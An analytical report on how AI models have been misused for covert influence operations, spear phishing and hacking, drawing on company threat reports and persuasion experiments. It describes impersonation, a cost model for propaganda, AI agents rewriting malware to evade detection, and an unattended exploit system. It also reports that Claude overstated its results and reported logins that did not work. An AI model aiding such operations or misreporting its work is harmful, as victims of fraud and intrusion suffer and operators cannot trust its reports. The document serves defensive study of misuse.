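Some of the most revealing cases of 2026 involved people who used ChatGPT for office work. In February OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked it to help edit status reports on covert campaigns. The operation involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026). Its members had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States and used forged court documents to try to get dissidents' social media accounts removed. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user's requests exposed the operation, although one of that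 size plainly did not depend on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty favorable to Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. Of the 36 articles on its site that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operation still relied on copying for its articles, while DCWeekly had begun to produce them with AI.

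In October OpenAI reported two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026). The Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators ran a research centre there through an invented manager called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees wrote much of its published research themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

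The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The operators claimed in one report that they had emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT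 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Category Five rating calls for some caution. OpenAI warned that the operators sometimes claimed successes that were not theirs, so their reports are unreliable. One politician's remark is also enough for that rating, and a far-right Polish politician was probably already inclined to criticise Bandera's admirers.

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and offered small and medium-sized outlets articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. It used ChatGPT to polish the English and draft the emails to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) named the London-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos among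 the places that ran them, though anyone can post in that section without an editor's approval.

The table gives the start and disclosure dates of the main cases that OpenAI rated. The start date is that of the earliest dated activity, which may have come before the operators used AI.

| Operation | Earliest dated activity | Made public | What AI did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Some ran for years before | May 2024 | Comments, articles, translation, code | None above 2 |
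| Stop News, Russia | By October 2024 | October 2024, again in October 2025 | Articles, images, video scripts | 3, later cut to 2 |
| High Five, Philippines | December 2024 | June 2025 | Bulk comments, sales pitches | 2 |
| Sneer Review, China | Early 2025 | June 2025 | Posts, replies, a staff performance review | Low 3 at most |
| VAGue Focus, China | Mid-2024 | June 2025 | Posts, false biographies, translated messages | Low 2 |
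| Campaign against American data centres, China | Not given | June 2026 | Cartoons and short posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | February 2025 | August 2026 | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark, Russia | By May 2026 | October 2026 | Mostly internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran | July 2025 | October 2026 | Polished articles and pitches, bulk comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

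### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a similar record. Its first threat report, in March 2025, described a commercial network that used Claude to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected notable and novel cases, so they do not show typical misuse.

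| Operation, as Anthropic attributed it | Earliest dated activity | What AI did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Station founded in 2017, AI use undated | Scripts, staff contracts, forged government papers | 4 |
| French advertising agency, about 70 false news sites | Mid-2025 | Wrote and slanted 8,913 articles or more | 2 |
| Turkish technology company, Malaysian politics | May 2026 | Built voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
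| Four users supplying Russian state media | Before September 2025 | Translated and rewrote news, wrote captions and scripts | Not rated |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | By the 2026 war | Plans, manuals, personas, posts | 3 |
| One operator in rural Bangladesh | Not given | Invented at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Members of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Not given | Impersonated an activist, ran Instagram accounts | 2 |
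| One operator in Kenya | Not given | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | By June 2026 | Reports, false testimony, files on critics | 3 |

The French agency came closest to the automated disinformation people feared in 2019. A single Claude account supplied some 70 sites with articles in about 20 languages. The articles gave real news stories opposite slants for different audiences, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles that Anthropic found got almost no response from real readers.

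The Bangladeshi operator, who had even fewer resources, rotated through 29 accounts and ran a program named "fake_news_3.py". It requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The stories were for video streams aimed at villagers who could not read well. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that they had spread further.

In the Central African Republic, a radio station founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, broadcast a Russian-speaking user's scripts every day. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found that operations reached the widest real audiences when state media carried their material on radio or television.

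The January 2023 forecast fits these cases fairly well. Firms in several countries sell propaganda, individuals run operations that once needed an office of staff, and operators write in languages they may not speak. But the forecast focused on text for the public, and much of the actual use was administrative. The user at the radio station had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the journalists' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

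### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the most detailed case that AI would change little in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that false stories are already plentiful and are read mostly by a small group of people who look for them, so a larger supply will mostly go unread. They also expected better quality to matter little, because propagandists can already make convincing fakes with simple tools and often don't bother. Tailored messages, they added, still have to reach the people they are meant for. Simon and Altay (2025) maintained this view in *Don't Panic (Yet)* after reviewing the evidence from the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan's study of election deepfakes also supports it.

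The ratings since then mostly support the view that text is not the bottleneck for influence operations. Operations that generated more text did not always go further. The French agency produced nearly 9,000 articles and reached Category Two, while Dark Clark reached Category Five using AI mainly for paperwork.

Bogus Bylines offers a closer comparison, because the same operators used the same model in two ways. Their articles in established outlets reached Category Four, while the comments they posted in batches reached Category Two. The articles and comments differed in how they were distributed, but also in length and purpose. Bot Mutiny reported that, across the 30 influence operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

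Experience may also matter. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over Prigozhin's influence operations. Anthropic also linked the Central African radio work to Politology. If both companies are right, the two Russian operations with the highest ratings belong to successors of the people behind the Internet Research Agency, who had run influence operations for years before language models became useful to them.

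Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, however, argued in October 2026 that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians. He told NPR that it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. Anthropic had said in September that adding Claude to an existing news operation let people with few resources produce far more than they could alone.

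Linvill's argument exposes a weakness in the idea of a distribution bottleneck, which assumes that writing and distribution are separate steps. Editors decide whether to distribute an article partly by reading it. Better English can therefore get an article published when someone pitches to a magazine in a second language, though it makes almost no difference to a comment posted under a news story with 23,000 others. The bottleneck argument is sound for bulk posting but much weaker for anything an editor or other gatekeeper must approve. How much weaker is uncertain, because nobody has published how many of the Iranians' pitches editors turned down, or how similar pitches did without AI.

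Operators can also get around the bottleneck through conversation, which Kapoor and Narayanan treated as a separate case in 2023. Members of the Iranian exile movement had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an impostor. The operation rated only Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but the scale is a poor measure of it, because a private conversation that persuades someone inside Iran to trust an impostor could do serious harm without any post spreading.

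The scale also rates operations one at a time. If AI lets ten times as many small groups run a campaign, each may stay in Category Two while the total amount of covert propaganda grows. Simon, Altay and Mercier would reply that the extra material competes for the same few readers. That is plausible for national politics in a large country, where voters already have more to read than they want. It is less certain in places with little local news, such as the villages the Bangladeshi operator targeted.

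None of this evidence measures opinions. No study has compared people who came across an AI-assisted operation in ordinary life with similar people who did not. Eady and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the Russian accounts of 2016. Most of the AI-assisted operations reached few people, so they are unlikely to have had a large effect on public opinion. For the rest, a large audience would not be proof of such an effect.

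### Late, hidden or both

The three explanations for the quiet after GPT-2 imply different dates for propagandists' adoption of AI. DCWeekly switched to AI text in September 2023, more than four and a half years after GPT-2's announcement in February 2019 but only ten months after ChatGPT's launch. No investigator has publicly identified an influence operation that relied on machine-written text between 2019 and 2022, though political networks were using AI-generated faces by the end of 2019. This pattern fits delay better than concealment, and it also counts against the idea that propagandists did not want AI. They took it up when it became easy to use, which was earlier for faces than for text.

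The dates do not rule out earlier hidden use. OpenAI started publishing detailed cases only in 2024, and an operator who ran GPT-2 on a private computer in 2020 would have left no records with any company. Machine-written text is also hard to recognise years later unless it contains leftover instructions.

Some operations that used AI stayed out of public view for a long time. OpenAI's report came fifteen months after the first of the Iranian articles, and the Burke Institute's website was exposed eighteen months after it was registered. The Philippine campaign, run by a marketing company that made little effort to look independent, was exposed after about six months. These are upper limits on how long AI use went undetected, since companies rarely publish when they first noticed an operation.

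Such a delay can mislead observers, as a case from Moldova shows. Before the country's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help spread invented claims about Moldova's president. Anthropic's nine cases cover operations it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so it stopped this one at least two months after the vote. It published the case a year after the vote. In October 2025, no AI company had reported the operation, and anyone who checked could have wrongly concluded that it had not happened.

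The 2023 forecast was that AI would make operations harder to find, but it has often made those that use commercial chatbots easier to find. The Chinese law enforcement user and the Russians in Latin America both described covert work to a company that could read what they typed. Linvill told NPR that the Russians' shortcut had helped get them caught. In the campaign against data centres, Chinese operators used an American model to criticise American AI. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as calling this ironic and saying that it did not know the reason.

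An operator can avoid that exposure by using an open-weight model, and some already split their work across several services. Stop News wrote its video scripts and image descriptions with ChatGPT, then made the videos with tools that OpenAI could not identify. Other operations have been discovered without help from any AI company. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) began with an email in which a "reporter" whom nobody could trace asked an advocacy group for an interview. Without that request, the group would have had no reason to look into the site. The article alleged that the site published machine-written attacks on critics of the AI industry, and that a political fund backed by OpenAI appeared to be paying for it.

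## Experiments and cost estimates made before misuse was seen

More than two years before DCWeekly switched to AI, researchers showed that a language model could write usable propaganda. In such tests, researchers give a model a task an offender might want done and compare the result with what people or existing tools produce. Sometimes they also measure how volunteers react. They can do this before anyone has misused the model, but the results apply only to someone who has already decided to use it.

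### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had early access to GPT-3 and in 2021 reported how well the model performed six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing many short messages on one theme | Excellent, with little human help |
| Writing a medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after extra training |
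| Rewriting news with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Inventing conspiracy theories | Easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, but the effect on followers was unclear |
| Writing divisive messages for particular groups | Credible within minutes when a person helped |
| Changing people's opinions | Some survey respondents changed their positions after reading messages that people had selected |

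In the opinion test, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages. This could still be a small change if few of them opposed sanctions beforehand.

CSET did not think GPT-3 could run a campaign alone. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET as saying that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. CSET regarded its results as a low estimate, because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. But it was unsure whether governments would choose to use such systems, and wrote of the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated disinformation.

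In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the subject of each. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person also gave an opinion on the other four subjects without reading anything about them.

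| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from better-written instructions | 52.7% |

The 52.7% figure overstates GPT-3's performance, because the researchers used the respondents' own answers to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess in advance which article would work. The other figures are more realistic, and they show that GPT-3's articles could nearly match the originals if a person spent a few minutes checking them.

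The DCWeekly case later supported the GPT-3 experiment's finding. The survey in *Generative propaganda* found the site's machine-written articles about as persuasive as its older ones. It used only articles about the war in Ukraine, so that a change of subject would not distort the comparison. The experiment was therefore a good forecast of quality, but it did not indicate that propagandists would take until late 2023 to use the technique on a known site.

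### A trial of AI-written phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent each person one of four kinds of simulated phishing email, chosen at random, and recorded who clicked on the link. They explained the deception afterwards.

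| Email | Share who clicked | Human time per email in the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing message | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | About 4 minutes |

Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to match experts. But each group in the trial had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the fully automated emails could be roughly 35% to 73%. The trial is good evidence that AI-written emails did better than an ordinary phishing message, but weak evidence that they equalled the experts' emails. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient.

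Most of the economic advantage came from the time saved. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment, a rate taken from ordinary marketing, and that each payment would bring in $136. After subtracting what an offender could earn at an average American wage, they estimated a profit of about $66 an hour for the automated emails and a loss of $31 an hour for the experts' emails. At lower Russian wages, an offender would have to target about 10,000 people to recover the cost of building the system.

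These estimates leave out the work of getting money from someone who clicks. Under the same assumptions, it takes about 79 automated emails to find one victim who pays. At American wages, the profit disappears if collecting each payment takes more than about two and a half hours, and better emails don't shorten that work.

More recent phishing studies have tested newer emails but mostly asked people for their opinions. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reported that participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than phishing emails from an existing collection, especially when the AI emails seemed personal. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the messages were simulated and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The researchers did not design that survey to estimate success in a real campaign, since people looking for a trick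 behave differently from people clearing an inbox. The small 2024 trial is better evidence than either study of how often people actually click.

### Persuasion by newer models

Tests of political persuasion have grown much larger and moved from articles to conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual, but they also made the models less accurate. A company that tests only the ordinary version of its model may therefore underestimate how persuasive an offender could make it with additional training.

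*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In one experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. An earlier study in a similar setting, using an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its average persuasive effect from 17 points to 13, but the same instruction slightly increased the other models' effects.

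However, the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. The researchers had also recruited the participants, whereas a propagandist must first get a stranger to stay in the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts at persuasion. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

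The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. Its messages shrank from nearly 300 words to about 50, and its advantage over debaters who had received coaching disappeared. A covert operation would need such limits, because an account that posts 300 words in under a second will not pass for a person. Even with these limits, the AI persuaded people about twice as well as the ordinary members of the public in the first experiment. Propaganda offices rarely employ champion debaters, so the AI could still greatly help an office with ordinary writers.

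These experiments support Kapoor and Narayanan's exception for personal conversation, but they do not show how often offenders will get the chance to have such conversations.

### The cost of a propaganda post

A model that writes well may not save an offender much money. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much AI would cut the cost of writing short social media posts. The estimate assumes that a person reviews everything the model writes and publishes only what is usable.

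| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's hourly wage | w | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| Posts a person writes in an hour | L | 5 to 25 |
| How many times faster it is to review a post than to write one | α | 2 to 10 |
| Price of one model output | c | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| Usable share of the output | p | Varied from 0 to 1 |
| Chance that the AI company catches the operator, per output | λ | Varied |
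| Cost of being caught | k | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |

The wages and workloads came mainly from reports and job advertisements about Russian operations. The review speeds came from studies of programmers using AI, so they are only a rough guide to propaganda. Using AI is cheaper when

(w / (αL) + c + λk) / p < w / L

The right side is the cost of a human-written post. The left side is the sum of the cost of reviewing an output, the price of generating it and the expected cost of being caught, divided by p because the operator also pays for unusable outputs.

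At the middle value of each range, a post written by a person costs 36.5 cents. A machine-generated post costs about 1 cent to generate and 6.1 cents to review. If 75% of the output is usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents, not counting any cost of being caught. The operator saves about 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million over 10 million posts. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs and got an average saving of about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

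On average, AI began to save money once about 25% of its output was usable. In the 2021 propaganda experiment, 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended point. That share is well above 25%, although making the intended point is a low standard for an article.

Musser also estimated that if propagandists' only alternative was to write everything by hand, an AI company would have to catch them about once in every 25 outputs to remove their incentive to use its model. If a slightly worse open-weight model was available, being caught much less often could be enough to make them switch to it. Training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts, so Musser doubted that even states would secretly train their own models for propaganda.

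### The same calculation with cheaper models

Lower AI prices hardly change these results. In 2023, 750 words from GPT-3.5 cost only a fifth of a cent (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*), so zero is a reasonable approximation of the current price of a short post. The table keeps Musser's middle values for wages and working speeds and leaves out the cost of being caught.

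| Method | Cost per usable post | Saving over 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 36.5 cents | None |
| AI at Musser's 2023 price, 75% usable, all reviewed | 9.4 cents | $2.70 million |
| Free AI, 75% usable, all reviewed | 8.1 cents | $2.84 million |
| Free AI, 100% usable, all reviewed | 6.1 cents | $3.04 million |
| Free AI, 100% usable, none reviewed | 0 cents | $3.65 million |

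Making the AI free adds only about $130,000 to the saving. Review is then the only cost left, and doing without the reviewer adds about $600,000. A better model therefore helps the operator mainly by producing text that nobody needs to check. Wages also matter more than AI prices. If the AI is free, doubling the writers' pay doubles the saving.

However, 10 million posts is a very large campaign. Musser found only three countries whose known covert activity on Twitter exceeded that number between late 2018 and the end of 2021. A Chinese operation used ChatGPT to generate 220 comments about a Pakistani activist, which would have saved it about $62 at a saving of 28 cents a post. Its operators may have used ChatGPT for convenience or better language, which the formula doesn't include.

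For a more cautious organisation, the saving may be too small to justify the change. An office that publishes 100,000 posts a year would save about $28,000, so it would lose money in the first year if retraining staff and getting approval cost $30,000. An office that publishes a million posts a year would save $284,000, far more than the same cost.

Exposure could be a much bigger deterrent than Musser assumed. Musser's cost of being caught covers only the time a worker needs to regain access, worth $6.84 on average. At that cost, an operator with free AI and 75% usable output would save money unless the AI company caught it more than once in about 32 outputs. But AI companies now publish what they find, and a report can expose a whole network. If the operator expects exposure to cost $100,000, a one in 470,000 chance of exposure per output would cancel the saving. An operator with that much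 to lose has good reason to use an open-weight model or keep its human writers.

Musser gave other reasons why propagandists might ignore a saving. A government department whose status depends on its headcount has little interest in replacing staff, whereas a private contractor can keep the money it saves. Managers may also be satisfied with a method that works well enough. Musser noted that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and suspected that ease of use influenced propagandists more than improvements in the technology's capabilities.

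### When a model performs well but nobody seems to misuse it

At the end of 2021, GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda, and Musser's model suggests that it would have saved money, but no investigator had identified an influence operation that used it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) helps analyze such cases by dividing the likelihood of a particular misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use.

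Plausibility means that the AI system can do the task at all. Testers usually judge this by acting as an offender would. Success shows that the system can do the task, but if they fail, they may only have missed the right approach, or the model may have needed extra training or tools. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, which counts a task as plausible even if the system only comes close to doing it.

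Performance covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and whether it is better than what offenders already have. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four germs that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary internet search. Later studies that made this comparison gave a less clear picture of the danger.

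Some performance tests take place outside the laboratory. In one that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only slightly less often. But researchers can't ethically give a new model to the Internet Research Agency to see how the agency would use it.

Observed use depends on who is misusing the system, for what and how often. It is the most direct evidence because it requires no guesses about what offenders want. But it is incomplete, because undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and groups that ignored one model may start using the next one.

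Under the framework, an analyst in 2021 would therefore not discount GPT-3's good performance because nobody had seen it misused, or assume from that performance that it was being misused in secret. The analyst would next check whether GPT-3 was really better than hiring writers or copying articles, whether anyone could detect its use, and what might change offenders' minds, as ChatGPT's simple interface later seems to have done.

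The framework is a good safeguard against relying on one kind of evidence, but it has no rule for combining different kinds into a probability. Two analysts could agree that GPT-3 was plausible as a propaganda tool, performed well and had no known misuse, and still disagree about whether the risk was 5% or 50%.

### Do laboratory results predict adoption?

Hughes and colleagues, whose Cambridge-led study examined underground forums, think researchers rely too heavily on laboratory tests. They call such work "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways" in the cybercrime underground. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most offenders cannot. Even a method offenders could copy may not improve their business, and may cost more than the ready-made scripts they already use. Hughes and colleagues compare these experiments with Rowhammer, a complex attack that corrupts a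 computer's memory. Researchers have demonstrated it, but it is largely absent from real cybercrime.

The objection is strongest for low-end misuse. Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded states and serious organised crime from their study, and they expect truly new methods to come from places with large research budgets, including state security services. A method that is too difficult for a forum member may be routine for an intelligence agency. Hughes and colleagues still expect strong barriers between inventing a method and using it in practice.

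Defenders of testing can reply that a company has to decide whether to release a model before it can observe any misuse of it. Tests give the company direct evidence of what the model can do while it can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Earlier technologies, cost estimates and expert forecasts can help too, but they don't provide that evidence. Anderljung and Hazell accept that no assessment before release will foresee every misuse, and they recommend continued monitoring afterwards.

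The tests predicted some things much better than others, and they were fairly good at identifying what propagandists would ask AI to write for the public. In 2021, CSET found that GPT-3 could rewrite news with a new slant, and DCWeekly began doing this with an OpenAI model about 28 months later. CSET also found that GPT-3 did best at writing short messages on a single theme, and many of the operations that AI companies later exposed used models to write comments in bulk.

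The experiments and cost estimates did not help predict when misuse would begin, and they missed some of the uses. None of CSET's six tasks covered the internal reports, staff contracts and performance reviews that propagandists later used chatbots for. Goldstein and Sastry describe a similar mistake from the 1980s, when American analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

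## What AI companies report about misuse of their models

Experiments did not show when offenders would start using AI, but AI companies keep records of what their customers ask for. Since February 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have used these records in threat reports, which describe misuse of their products that they found and stopped. Many of the influence operations described earlier became public through these reports. The reports also cover hacking, fraud and, since September 2026, biology. In most of them, the company judged how new the misuse was and how much the AI had helped.

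### From answering questions to running attacks

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models to do research, translate text, debug code and draft phishing emails. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited, incremental help, and Microsoft had not seen any particularly new kind of attack.

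Google published a similar review of its Gemini chatbot in January 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, state-sponsored groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini for security research, coding and creating content meant to influence online audiences. Anvilogic's *Google Unveils State-Sponsored Hackers’ AI Experiments on Gemini* (2025) quotes Google's conclusion that the hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities".

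By August 2025 the AI was doing much more. Anthropic (2025) reported several ordinary frauds, including a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen card details, and one far more serious case. An extortionist had used Claude as an agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions) to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The extortionist sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

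Three months later Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also overstated its results and reported login details that did not work, so people still had to check its findings.

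That same month, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious programs that consult an AI model while they run. In June 2025, Google found APT28, a hacking group from Russian military intelligence, using one against Ukraine to collect documents from victims' computers. APT28 was also among the five groups Microsoft reported in February 2024, when it was mostly asking a chatbot about satellites and radar. Google called the change a "new operational phase of AI abuse", though it described the technique as nascent.

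In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help them develop malware. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the company believed someone had developed with AI. The criminal behind it planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thought that finding the exploit first might have prevented this. In another 2026 case, described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

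Google subtitled its November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Its investigators had found a system they called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. The system analyzes new software patches to identify the flaws they fix, then writes attacks and launches them at computers that have not yet installed the patches. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believed no person had taken part at any stage of the intrusion.

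Mancini (2026), writing for The Hill, described the same finding differently, reporting that Google had put the threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. Both accounts can be right if someone set the system up, gave it a target and then let it run unattended. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some AI-written exploits did not work.

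The table gives each company's judgement at the time.

| Published | Company | Who used the AI | What the AI did | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Five state-linked groups | Research, translation, code | Limited, incremental help |
| January 2025 | Google | State-sponsored groups from over 20 countries | Research, code, online content | "Not yet developing novel capabilities" |
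| August 2025 | Anthropic | One extortionist | Helped rob and extort at least 17 organisations | Unprecedented use of AI |
| November 2025 | Google | APT28 and others | Wrote commands for malware as it ran | "New operational phase", but nascent |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese state-sponsored group | Most of the work in spying on about 30 targets | First large attack run mostly by AI |
| May 2026 | Google | A criminal, among others | Helped develop a zero-day exploit | "Industrial-scale" use |
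| September 2026 | Anthropic | Spies, criminals, a lone activist | Carried out or coordinated most of the attacks | No "entirely novel technique" |
| November 2026 | Google | Russian-speaking hackers, affiliation unknown | Found flaws and attacked them unattended | "A significant threshold" |

### An order of tasks, but not of offenders

State-linked groups were in the first report, so the table does not show amateurs first and states last. That does not prove that states came first, because Microsoft already tracked those groups and could recognise them, while a teenager who asked for the same code would probably have gone unnoticed.

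After that, neither state groups nor criminals led consistently. The state group APT28 was using AI-assisted malware in real attacks while a similar program, which appeared to Google to be the work of financially motivated criminals, was still being tested. A criminal ran the first large campaign that used an AI agent, and the Chinese state group's campaign came to light three months later. In May 2026 a criminal had the first AI-developed zero-day exploit, while Chinese and North Korean groups had shown what Google called "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws.

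The tasks hackers give AI have followed an order. In 2024 they asked for advice and bits of code, in 2025 some had AI carry out most of an intrusion, and in late 2026 Google found a system that could work unattended. But this is also the order in which AI companies made these tasks possible. Models in early 2024 could not reliably work through a stranger's network for hours, so nobody could misuse them that way. A forecaster would have learned more from what each new model could do than from who had misused the previous one.

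The dates in the table are publication dates, and the misuse could have begun much earlier. In February 2026 Google reported that attackers were only beginning to take an interest in using agents to develop malware, although Anthropic had already reported a state group using agents to run a whole campaign. Google's remark covered a narrower use, and the two companies also have different customers. Publication adds a further delay, which ranged from weeks to about nine months for the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

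### Hacking

The September 2026 report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Its hacking cases are the best evidence so far that AI can give offenders substantial uplift, meaning that they can do much more harm with a model than without one.

In one case, Anthropic found Russian-speaking operators whose work matched public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. When security software began detecting their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Defenders used to gain some time when they identified a group's tools,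 because the group had to write new ones by hand.

A lone French-speaking activist carried out an operation of similar scale, using Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and built a search engine to look up by name people connected to a political movement.

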